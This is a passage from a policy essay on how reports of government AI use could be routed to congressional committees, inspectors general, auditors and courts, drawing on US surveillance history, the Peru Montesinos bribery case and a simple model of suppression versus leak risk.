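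### Briefing a few leaders: the 2001 surveillance programme

Adler and colleagues also describe in detail what happens when the executive tells only a few legislators. Their memorandum relies partly on the memories of Rockefeller, a Democrat, and his staff, so it presents his side, but it also quotes letters and hearings.

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain communications inside the United States without orders from the surveillance court. Officials first briefed Congress three weeks later, and told only the senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's intelligence committee. In October 2002, 13 of the 15 senators and 18 of the 20 House members on those committees still knew nothing about the programme. That month the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, told them at a public hearing to ask their constituents where the line between security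 and liberty should be.

Rockefeller became the Senate committee's vice chairman in January 2003. After a briefing in July, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter, which Cheney never answered. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

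The committee's leaders got no further briefing until March 2004, when the Justice Department was refusing to certify that part of the programme was legal. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, Hayden decided to continue the programme partly because the legislators he had just briefed supported it. After the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, the administration argued that Congress had fully supported it, and Rockefeller then released his letter.

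The Washington Times (2005) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned. In the statement reprinted in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, Roberts argued that Rockefeller had other remedies and had not used them. This is partly fair, since Rockefeller could have pressed for a vote on disclosure, but most of the people voting would not have known what the vote was about.

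The briefings gave the executive a defence without giving Congress much control. A rule for reporting AI use could easily have the same result.

### Designing the notice

The executive should inform the whole committee by default. US law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions, which are secret operations abroad, to eight congressional leaders, though since 2010 the president has also had to give the other committee members a general description. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but withholding the surveillance programme from Congress did not prevent one. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said that he had told the Times about it. If an AI operation is too sensitive for the full committee, the rule could restrict the report to the leaders for a short fixed period, after which the other members would receive it automatically.

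Advance notice is much more useful than notice afterwards, because officials can still change their plans without admitting a mistake. This matters especially for AI, since a notice three weeks late would arrive when most of an agency's 30 days of early access to a new model were over. An exception for emergencies is reasonable if notice is still due within hours rather than weeks.

Legislators also need staff who understand the technology. If a police agency says it is only "testing" a model, a senator may accept that, while an engineer would ask why the test account can open live case files. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (January 2026) urged Congress to improve its ability to gather information. Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance, but their staff need one, and the executive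 decides who gets it. When the Bush administration finally gave the whole Senate committee access to information about the programme in 2006, it admitted three staff members but not the Democrats' lawyer. A disclosure rule should let each party choose its own experts and should set a deadline for clearing them.

The minority party should get the same report on the same day as the majority. It also needs the power to follow up, because a chairman who belongs to the president's party may not want to. An old US law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from an agency, although courts have not settled whether the members can enforce such a request. A rule on AI could give a third of a committee the right to demand the records behind a report, and state that those members can sue to get them.

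An agency can delay or soften a report that passes through it. In 2006 Rockefeller asked for the president's orders and the legal opinions on the surveillance programme. By September, according to Adler and colleagues, he had received only faxed talking points. If an AI developer sends its report to the committee and the regulator at the same time, each can notice when the other ignores it.

Direct reporting has another advantage in the Senate. The president's chance to object applies to classified information that the executive supplied, and a company's own records are often not classified. But the company may not know what an agency did with its model, so the committee needs a report from the company on who had access and another from the agency on how it used the model.

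### When the agency under investigation supplies the computers

A committee with broad access, expert staff and a determined chair can still depend on the agency it is investigating. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began examining the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Its staff worked on CIA premises, on computers the CIA provided (Inquirer, *CIA improperly searched computer network*, 2014).

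The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three technicians) had improperly opened the Senate staff's files or caused others to. After the CIA's director had ordered a halt to the agency's review, security officers, unaware of his order, also searched the majority staff's emails by keyword and read some of them. The CIA reported Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, based on inaccurate information. The department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

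According to *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (Dilanian, 2014), CIA director John Brennan had insisted for months that the agency had little to be ashamed of. He apologised to the committee's leaders after the inspector general's findings. A CIA accountability board later recommended no discipline for the five employees.

In December 2014, after months of argument with the executive over redactions, the committee released a summary of about 500 pages. The full report, about 6,700 pages, stayed secret. Republicans took control of the Senate the next month, and the new chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive to return its copies of the full report. If the argument over redactions had lasted a few weeks longer, the public might not have seen even the summary.

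For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to let congressional staff read an agency's usage logs only on the agency's system. The agency could see which logs the staff read, then prepare its answers or remove the logs. The committee should keep its own copy on computers the executive does not run, even though this gives foreign spies one more place to attack.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse inside a government agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Congress created the system in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. Inspectors general can read secret records that most legislators never see, and in the CIA case, one contradicted his own director. They could check whether an agency's AI logs match what it tells Congress.

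But presidents nominate inspectors general and can remove them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Congress tightened the rules in 2022, after President Trump dismissed two inspectors general in 2020 and said only that he had lost confidence in them. A president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and a proper explanation before removing one.

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without the required 30 days' notice, including those of all but two cabinet departments. AccessWDUN (2025) reports that each received the same two-sentence email, citing "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. In September, a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that she did not consider the loss of 30 days of work irreparable harm,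 because Trump could have given proper notice and removed them again a month later.

A president can easily remove inspectors general, which is a serious weakness in reporting to them. The law was supposed to give Congress a month to react before a removal, but the president did not wait, and the court did not restore that month. The president also fired the inspectors general at most of the big departments in a single batch of emails, so sending a report to several of them gives much less protection than their number suggests. The government's lawyers argued that a president needs no cause to fire them. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling in June 2026 has since made it harder for Congress to restrict removals.

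An inspector general can still be a good second recipient of companies' reports. A disclosure law could require companies to send a copy of each report directly to a congressional committee, and require the inspector general's office to give the committee its files on open AI cases whenever a president removes the inspector general. The law would have to assign the handover to a career official, since the dismissed inspector general may lose access to the building that day.

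### Government auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, is better protected because it works for Congress. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a 15-year term with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove the Comptroller General early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified reasons.

GAO can start an audit without a request from a committee chairman, as it did for a study of how agencies protect privacy when they use AI. GAO also found that agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024 without systematically collecting lessons from what they bought, according to *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (Lyskawa, 2026).

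These audits are useful for finding out which ordinary agencies have bought AI, but they are much less useful for overseeing intelligence work. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not when the president designates the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Audits also often take many months, and a plot that relies on AI could be over by then.

### Forethought's proposals

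In addition to the AI logs and automatic flags discussed earlier, Forethought suggests giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and giving whistleblowers in that field a protected way to talk to Congress.

Logs could make AI easier to audit than people. An official who plans to punish the president's opponents may never write the plan down. But if an AI system carries it out, its logs will contain its instructions and often its reasoning, and other AI systems can search those logs much faster than a human investigator can.

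Suppose a tax official asks a model to rank people for audits, and the model opens a file of donations to opposition parties. The log records the official's account, the request, the files and the result. A program detects that someone has combined political data with tax enforcement, and sends the entry to the senior member of each party on a legislative committee. No one in the tax office has to take the risk of reporting the official, and the official's superior doesn't decide whether the entry is important enough to send.

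An abusive executive could get around this by running the model on a computer that keeps no logs, splitting the job into requests that look harmless, or changing the definition of "suspicious". To make this harder, the committee rather than the agency should control the flagging rules. The agency should also report its total number of AI requests every day, so that a sudden fall or a missing report serves as a warning. An unlogged computer would still go unnoticed unless an auditor found it or an employee reported it.

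False alarms are another problem. If an agency makes a million AI requests a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, the committee gets 1,000 false alarms daily. A small staff could not read them all and could easily miss a real case. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but miss more abuses. Software could group similar cases, and staff could check a random sample of everything else. Both would need technical expertise that Congress lacks. Forethought suggests training for lawmakers, fellowships for technical experts, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

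The logs would also be dangerous because they would show what intelligence agencies were investigating, and a committee that could search them freely could use them against its opponents. Sending the committee only flagged entries and random samples reduces this risk but also limits what an honest committee can find.

Forethought thinks its ideas have a realistic chance of becoming law in the United States because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and adding a provision to one of these is easier than passing a separate law.

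### When one party controls both branches

A legislature is least reliable as a watchdog when the president's party controls it. In February 2006 Rockefeller, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a full investigation of the surveillance programme. Roberts blocked a vote until March 7, according to FAS, and the committee then rejected the proposal. In *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today*, Rockefeller (2006) complained that his Republican colleagues "would prefer to operate in the dark".

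Party loyalty has limits, though. That June the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006) wrote to Cheney to put his objections on the public record, a much weaker step than a subpoena. He added that it was "neither pleasant nor easy" to challenge an administration of his own party.

A recent dispute shows how much the majority can control. In November 2026 House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of a closed-door session with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about how its chips reached China. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, wanted to attend and that Democrats had no say in the decision. Huang met Himes anyway, to the chairman's annoyance, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence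 Committee* (2026). A company's chief executive can choose to hold such a meeting, but an official whose superiors have ordered silence takes a much greater risk by doing so.

Some of Forethought's proposals would work better than others when the president's party controls Congress. A friendly chairman could ignore every flag, and the majority could cut GAO's budget. The protected route for whistleblowers would be more reliable, provided it led to members of both parties, and so would automatic flags, if the minority also received them and could speak about them in the chamber. Without those rights, an abusive president would face little more resistance from a committee than from his own regulator.

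### What changes in January 2027

*Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They take control on January 3 and could then subpoena the unpublished framework for reviewing AI models, the legal reasoning behind it, and the names of the trusted partners. If the White House refused, they could ask the companies that attended the August briefing.

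Lawmakers seem likely to request a lot of information. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries they have announced, with categories for AI companies, surveillance, and ties between the White House and the industry. Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats have chosen as the next Speaker, is creating a select committee on AI. That could give developers one expert committee to report to instead of several rival ones, though Solender and Curi warn that existing committees may be reluctant to give up their power.

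The executive can resist congressional oversight. In November the White House counsel warned the incoming Oversight chairman, Robert Garcia, in a letter that the administration "will not be cowed by unlawful process", according to Skinner (2026), in *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*. Congress can hold an official who defies a subpoena in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can sue instead, but that may take years. Companies have fewer grounds for refusing, so the new majority will probably learn more from developers than from agencies.

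The last comparable change, when Democrats took over Congress in January 2007, is mildly encouraging. On January 17, the attorney general announced that the surveillance programme would operate under court orders. The timing suggests that the election mattered, but the administration was also facing lawsuits across the country and had already had a year of bad publicity.

An opposition majority may care more about embarrassing the president than about protecting secrets, and it may lose the next election. Democrats could use the next two years to give the minority party permanent rights to AI reports, which would restrain them while they hold the majority and protect them if they lose it. They could attach those rights to the annual defence bill, which even a hostile president would find awkward to veto.

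## Reporting to courts

An election can change who runs a congressional committee, but it does not remove federal judges. US presidents nominate these judges, who then serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. A court can therefore check a president even when the president's party controls Congress. Courts also have powers that regulators and committees lack.

### What a judge can and cannot do

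A judge can order an agency or a company to produce a record and can read it in private. If the record shows abuse, the judge can order the executive branch to stop. Anyone who defies these orders risks fines or jail for contempt of court. A regulator that found the same abuse could usually only report it to its superiors, and a legislative committee would need a court's help to enforce its subpoena.

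Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how fast a court can move. The company sued in March 2026 after the Defense Department declared it a threat to the US supply chain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin blocked the administration's ban on Anthropic's technology that month but suspended her order for seven days so the government could appeal. According to the ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the government had given the company no chance to respond and had ignored safeguards Congress required. In April, however, an appeals court declined to pause the Pentagon's declaration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The final ruling against the government did not come until August.

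Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done and could show that it was losing business. US courts generally hear a lawsuit only if the person suing has standing, meaning that the act they complain about has injured them. Someone whom an AI system secretly picked for a tax audit would not know to complain.

Judges also depend on the executive to obey them. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department. Even a clear legal duty to consult a court may have little effect. From 2018 to 2024, the FBI needed a warrant in certain criminal investigations before it could read Americans' messages from one surveillance programme. Goitein (2026) told the Senate in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* that the FBI never complied with this requirement.

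### Approving a use in advance

One way around the standing problem is to make the government ask a judge before it acts. Congress did this for intelligence work in 1978, after revelations that agencies had spied on civil rights activists and political opponents. It created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has 11 federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must generally show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

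Telling a suspected spy about the hearing would defeat its purpose, so the judge usually hears only from the government. This makes mistakes harder to catch. The court approved all four of the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign aide. The Justice Department's inspector general later found more than a dozen significant errors or omissions in them, Fox News reports.

The court's approval rate is higher for final applications than for proposed ones. The Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications and reports that the court approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified eight. The courts' own administrators count proposed applications, which the government must submit at least a week earlier. Of 257 proposals, judges granted 157 as written, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so they changed or refused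 39%.

The second count is a better guide to what the judges do, because a government lawyer who expects to lose will rewrite or withdraw an application before it becomes final. It may understate their influence, since the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains that it leaves out cases where the government improved its own application after the court examined it. But some of the changes it includes are minor, such as an extra reporting requirement. Neither count shows how often a judge would have refused after hearing from an opponent.

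The court's most famous mistake was misreading a law. From 2006 it ordered phone companies to give the NSA their call records in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The law covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the court accepted that an entire database could be relevant because investigators might find terrorists' contacts in it. Hardly anyone outside the government knew about this interpretation.

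The blog emptywheel noted that neither the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 2006 order nor its 2008 opinion on the programme was comprehensive. The court gave a full explanation in August 2013, in *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had revealed the collection. The opinion shows how one-sided the process was. The judge heard Justice Department lawyers and witnesses from the FBI and NSA, sealed the transcript at the government's request, and cited the government's own statement that it had not recently broken the rules.

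Three ordinary federal courts later ruled the programme unlawful, according to Goitein. One of them, an appeals court, held in May 2015 that the law had never authorised it. Congress banned the bulk collection the next month, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records. These courts heard from both sides only because a leak had given the programme's opponents enough evidence to sue.

### The outside advisers

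The 2015 law also added outside advisers, known as amici curiae, to the surveillance court. A judge must appoint at least one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021) examined the published decisions from the first five years and called the record "mixed at best". The court had appointed no adviser in several cases that seemed to raise obviously new questions. Goitein adds that advisers see too little of the underlying evidence and cannot secure an appeal if the government wins.

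In 2024 Congress made appointing advisers the default when the court reviews Section 702, a programme that collects foreigners' messages from US companies without a separate court order for each target. But it also limited advisers to the issues the court gives them, which makes it harder for them to point out what the judge has missed. It told the court to prefer advisers with experience of intelligence collection, which in practice favours former officials.

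Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but the rules on advisers are in a different part of the law and remain in force. Surveillance under the programme also continues because the court reportedly approved it for a year in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

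The court's list of *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* has ten names, including four technologists. None of the technologists was among the five people the surveillance courts appointed in 2024. Two lawyers joined the list in February 2026. Republican lawmakers objected to one of them, Jennifer Daskal, because she had helped set up a Biden administration board on disinformation. Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed giving Congress a say in choosing advisers. A more ambitious reform would have given advisers more evidence and let them seek appeals. The Senate passed it by 77 votes to 19 in 2020, but the bill it was attached to failed.

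### A secret ruling against the government

The court reportedly criticized the government when it gave its approval in March 2026. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the court had ordered agencies to rebuild the software filters they use to search the collected data. The opinion is secret. By law, the executive has 180 days to review such an opinion and publish what it safely can.

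The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted a classified FISA court opinion released within 15 days, according to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The executive missed even the 180-day deadline in September, according to Baratta (2026), *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. On November 24, EPIC, a privacy group, sued to get the opinion. A year earlier, the executive had published the equivalent opinion just within 180 days, according to ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

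The judges apparently found a problem and ordered a remedy, but the executive still controlled whether the public could read about it. A court that reviews AI use should be able to publish a summary itself.

### Reviewing a refusal to disclose

A judge's second role is to decide whether the government may keep a record secret, as in Protect Democracy's suit over the framework for reviewing AI models. The judge can read the withheld record without showing it to the requester. This is the simplest way to test a claim that every sentence of a document is too dangerous to release.

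Judges do not have to inspect the records themselves, and many rely on the agency's sworn description instead. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that FOIA did not let judges inspect classified records to separate the secret parts from the rest. Congress changed the law the next year, overriding President Ford's veto, but judges still usually defer on national security if the agency's explanation is detailed and plausible. They have good reason to be cautious, because a judge may not know which detail would help a foreign spy, and nobody can take back a published secret. But judges who defer are assuming that the agency is honest, which is in doubt in scenarios B and C. A judge advised by an independent expert would have less need to assume this.

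Winning a case does not guarantee quick disclosure. The Cato Institute (2026), which sued for records of FBI violations under Section 702, reports that the FBI finished reviewing them five days after a judge's order in March but then held them for more than two weeks. It also withheld another 14 pages in full. In another case that FOIA Advisor (2026) summarises, a judge accepted that records would be very useful for a deposition on April 14 but denied an emergency request, partly because the information would not lose its value over time. That reasoning would be dangerous if an AI system could help someone seize power within weeks.

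The government has a stronger tool in other lawsuits, the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a case if disclosure might harm national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a suit by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The Court accepted the government's claim without reading the accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

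The state-secrets privilege can end a lawsuit if the government says it needs secret evidence to defend itself. In April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a lower court's decision without deciding whether a judge must first examine that evidence and rule on the merits, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). The case, about FBI surveillance and religious discrimination, began in 2011 and has gone back to the trial court.

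A person who sued over secret AI surveillance could lose because the best evidence would be the agency's own logs, which the government could withhold under the state secrets privilege. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a procedure in surveillance law that lets judges inspect evidence privately did not override the privilege. A law on AI should therefore state explicitly that the privilege cannot keep logs from the judge, even if it keeps them from the public and the person suing.

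### Holding sealed records for a later dispute

A court can also protect evidence before anyone expects a dispute. When a US police wiretap ends, officers must bring the recordings to a judge, who seals them, and nobody may destroy them for at least ten years. An agency could do the same with a copy of its AI logs. Officials would then know that deleting the original would leave another copy, and the court would not have to read millions of entries unless somebody gave it a reason.

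The Constitution limits federal courts to real cases, so they cannot serve as general archives. The law would have to attach the logs to something a judge already supervises, such as an approved surveillance programme. The director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts complains of "relentless cyberattacks on our systems" in its *Annual Report 2025*, so the court should keep these records on computers with no outside connection.

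### A sample court route for AI

The table combines these roles in one possible design. The time limits are starting points for debate.

| Question | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a filing? | An agency wants to use a frontier model secretly on people inside the country, or to leave an entry out of a public notice. The developer separately files a sealed record of each agency's access. | People harmed in secret cannot sue. |
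| Who argues against the government? | Two full-time advocates. Each party's leaders in Congress nominate one, and the court appoints them. They can see the whole file, raise any issue and appeal. | The surveillance court's advisers lack these powers. |
| Who has technical help? | The judge and the advocates share engineers who already have security clearances and can inspect logs and test the model. | Lawyers may miss a misleading technical claim. |
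| What must the court publish? | Within 14 days of its decision, a summary naming the department, the kind of use, the legal question, the outcome and any violations. | The executive can delay a full opinion. |
| What if the court is late? | A proposed use cannot start without approval. If the court has not ruled on a withheld entry within 30 days, the entry goes to senior legislators from both parties. | Otherwise the executive benefits from delay. |

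An emergency exception could let an agency start using an AI system immediately but require it to stop if the court hasn't approved the use within 72 hours. An abuser might call everything an emergency, so the court should publish how often each department uses the exception.

If a model receives a million requests a day, a judge could not approve each one and would have to approve whole programmes instead. Section 702 shows the danger of this, because the court reviewed the general procedures but the agencies chose the targets, of which there were 291,824 in 2024. The court's engineers should therefore check a random sample of individual requests against the purpose the judge approved.

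### If the executive acts alone

In scenario B, suppose the invented Office of Public Order from the earlier notice tells the court that it is only testing Northfield AI's model, while its staff use the model to find the organisers of a protest. Northfield's sealed record shows that access continued after the stated end date. The advocates ask for the logs, their engineers find the protesters' names, and the judge orders the office to stop.

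If the office ignores the order, the judge can order Northfield to cut off the office's access. This may be more effective, because a company has more to fear from contempt of court than a president does, and the order gives the company a legal reason to refuse the government. A reluctant company can also go to court itself. Goitein describes a secret challenge in which the surveillance court ruled that the law did not cover a certain type of provider, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing. But the government then persuaded Congress to widen the law so much that, in her view, the government could compel nearly any business to help.

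Like the public notice, reporting to courts would fail if the office secretly ran its own copy of the model, because the judge would have no reason to ask for the logs.

### If the company helps

In scenario C, Northfield's leaders are part of the scheme and file a false record that matches the agency's, so neither side complains to the judge. Companies may also fail to object when there is no conspiracy, as the phone-records programme shows. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 14-01 Opinion and Order* (2014) quotes the court's finding from the year before that no company ordered to hand over bulk phone records had ever challenged the order.

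The advocates would therefore need the power to open a case without a complaint, and the engineers would need to inspect developers at random. Even then, the conspirators could show the engineers one data centre and use another. An employee who knew about the second one could tell the advocates in confidence, and the judge could order a search. But federal agents would normally carry out that search, and they answer to the president. Congress, the states and other employees would at least learn from a published summary that a judge had ordered the search.

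## How many recipients to choose, and how independent they must be

A president can dismiss a regulator, a majority party can block a committee, and a court may never learn that anything is wrong. No single recipient is safe from every abuser, so a designer will usually want to send sensitive reports to more than one. Each extra recipient makes a report harder to suppress, but also increases the chance that it leaks.

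### Why silencing many can cost more than silencing one

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a leader who pays news outlets to hide bad news from voters. All n outlets hold the same proof that the leader is bad, and those that report it split *a* in extra revenue equally. The leader gains *r* from staying in office. The payments are wasteful, so giving an outlet $1 of benefit costs the leader τ dollars.

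With five outlets, each will demand all of *a* to stay silent, even though it would earn only a fifth of *a* if they all reported the story. If the other four have agreed to stay silent, the fifth could break the story alone and earn all of *a*. Silencing all n outlets therefore costs n × τ × *a*. If that is more than *r*, the leader pays nobody, because one honest outlet is enough to inform every voter.

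Suppose an exclusive story is worth $10 million to an outlet, favours cost the leader twice what they deliver, and the leader values staying in office at $110 million. Each outlet then costs $20 million to silence, so the leader would pay $100 million to silence five outlets but not $120 million to silence six. The sixth outlet protects voters even though it has no information that the others lack.

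Besley and Prat measure an outlet's independence by τ, the difficulty of passing favours to it. They expect τ to be low for most state-owned media and high for private companies with many shareholders. If τ in the example rose from 2 to 4, three outlets would give as much protection as six did before, so greater independence can make up for having fewer outlets.

They also compared 88 countries and found that heads of government had been in office for an average of 5.3 years where newspaper ownership was spread out and 10.8 years where it was concentrated. This fits the theory, but they warn against reading it as cause and effect, since a long-serving ruler may have caused the concentration.

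Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI reports. It assumes that all the outlets have the same verifiable proof and that any one of them can inform everyone. A recipient who must keep a report confidential cannot inform everyone. Such a recipient may also gain nothing from exposing an abuse, which makes *a* close to zero, so the government would need to offer very little for its silence. Opposition politicians have a stronger incentive to speak, because exposing the government may win them votes.

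The model also covers only favours. A leader has to pay every bribe, but doesn't have to carry out a credible threat if everyone obeys it, and one secrecy order can reach many recipients at once. Adding recipients therefore helps much less against threats and orders.

In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, and the leader bribes only those good enough to find the story. A disclosure rule should likewise count only recipients who can understand the report. In another extension, the leader offers exclusive interviews instead of money. This works less well with many outlets, because an interview is worth little to each outlet if twenty of them share it. Early access to an AI model or a private White House briefing could secure silence in the same way, and would also lose value as more companies received it.

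### Dividing the work among regulators

A company can also bribe its regulators. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that dividing the monitoring among several self-interested regulators can make bribery easier to prevent, because each regulator has only part of the information about the company.

Suppose a company has two secrets. Hiding the first is worth $10 million if the second is still hidden, but only $4 million if somebody has exposed the second. A regulator who sees both secrets knows when to demand a $10 million bribe. A regulator who sees only the first, and wants to be sure the company will accept, can demand no more than $4 million, so the government can keep that regulator honest with a smaller reward.

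The result depends on regulators making only offers that the company is certain to accept, which Laffont and Martimort call "safe". A bolder regulator might demand $10 million and risk a refusal. The result also requires that the regulators not pool what they know, and that an honest authority set the rules and pay the rewards. The theory is therefore most useful in scenario A, where company leaders act alone, because in scenarios B and C the authority above the regulators is itself a suspect.

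In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, whose duties overlapped with the Justice Department's enforcement of competition law. The official reason was the department's workload, but *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) suggests that Congress may also have wanted the two to compete, which would limit each one's discretion. Since the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling in 2026, the president can dismiss the heads of both. There are still two enforcers, but they are less independent of each other.

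### What Peru's spy chief paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s. He bribed politicians, judges and the news media, and kept receipts, signed contracts and videotapes of himself handing over cash. He could use the tapes against anyone who turned on him. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare what he paid different watchdogs from 1998 to 2000, when he was trying to win Fujimori a third term. They also drew on congressional investigations, testimony, press reports and their own interviews.

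| Who took the bribes | Typical monthly bribe | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges, partly a guess |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million |

One reason for the difference is that Montesinos did not need every politician or judge. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five more to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges. But he had to buy every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could expose him.

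Television owners were also richer than judges, though many of their channels were deep in debt. And television could do more damage, because millions of viewers would hear about an abuse and know that the others had heard too.

When bribery failed, Montesinos could use coercion. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, later said he had refused $19 million for control of its news. The government stripped him of his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to other shareholders. This caused protests in Lima and condemnation abroad, but capturing a judge had made it easier to capture a broadcaster. Watchdogs that seem separate may likewise fail together if capturing one makes it easier to capture another.

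Montesinos left one private channel unbribed: Channel N, a cable news service with only tens of thousands of subscribers. He may have thought it too small to matter, or its owners may have refused a bribe, since they also owned a respected newspaper and valued its reputation. In September 2000 two opposition politicians obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken it from his office. Channel N broadcast the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bribed channels then began showing it too, and the government soon fell.

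In Peru, one small outlet helped bring down a government that had bought nearly all the others, but a single case cannot establish how often this happens. McMillan and Zoido describe a similar scandal in Ukraine, where an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma in 2000. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in power. Fujimori was already weak because the economy was doing badly and many people thought he had rigged his re-election. The Peruvian evidence was also on video, which was harder to deny.

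The bribes also reflect what Montesinos believed, and he may have been wrong about Channel N. McMillan and Zoido acknowledge that their finding comes only from Peru in the 1990s, but suggest it may hold in other new democracies. The most useful lesson for a disclosure rule is that a body that needs a majority to act is cheaper to capture than a group whose members can each speak alone.

### An illustrative model of suppression and leaks

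The calculation below shows how the number of recipients and their independence interact. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a developer sends the same report to n recipients. With probability c, a common cause such as a president's order stops all of them. Otherwise, the executive suppresses each one independently with probability p. One surviving recipient is enough to expose the abuse, so the chance of complete suppression is:

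c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With c = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the chance is 0.65 for one recipient and 0.39 for three. Adding more recipients cannot bring it below 0.3. Reducing c to 0.1 lowers the chance for three recipients to 0.21.

Now suppose each recipient has a probability q = 0.05 of leaking the report to an enemy or a rival. The chance that at least one of n recipients leaks it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If suppression does 100 units of harm and a leak does 50, the expected harm is 100 times the chance of suppression plus 50 times the chance of a leak.

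| Recipients | Chance of suppression, c = 0.3 | Chance of suppression, c = 0.1 | Chance of a leak | Expected loss, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 45.9 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 43.6 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 43.5 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 44.3 |

Five recipients are best, but only very slightly better than four. Most of the benefit comes from adding the second and third. After that, making the recipients more independent helps far more than adding another. Two recipients with c = 0.1 have a 0.33 chance of failing together, while five who share a boss, with c = 0.6, have a 0.61 chance. President Trump's dismissal of 17 inspectors general in one evening shows how high c can be for officials who answer to the same person.

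The best number changes with the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it names.

| Assumption | Best number | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5 | 43.5 |
| Recipients share fewer weaknesses: c = 0.1 | 5 | 24.1 |
| Recipients leak more often: q = 0.15 | 3 | 58.0 |
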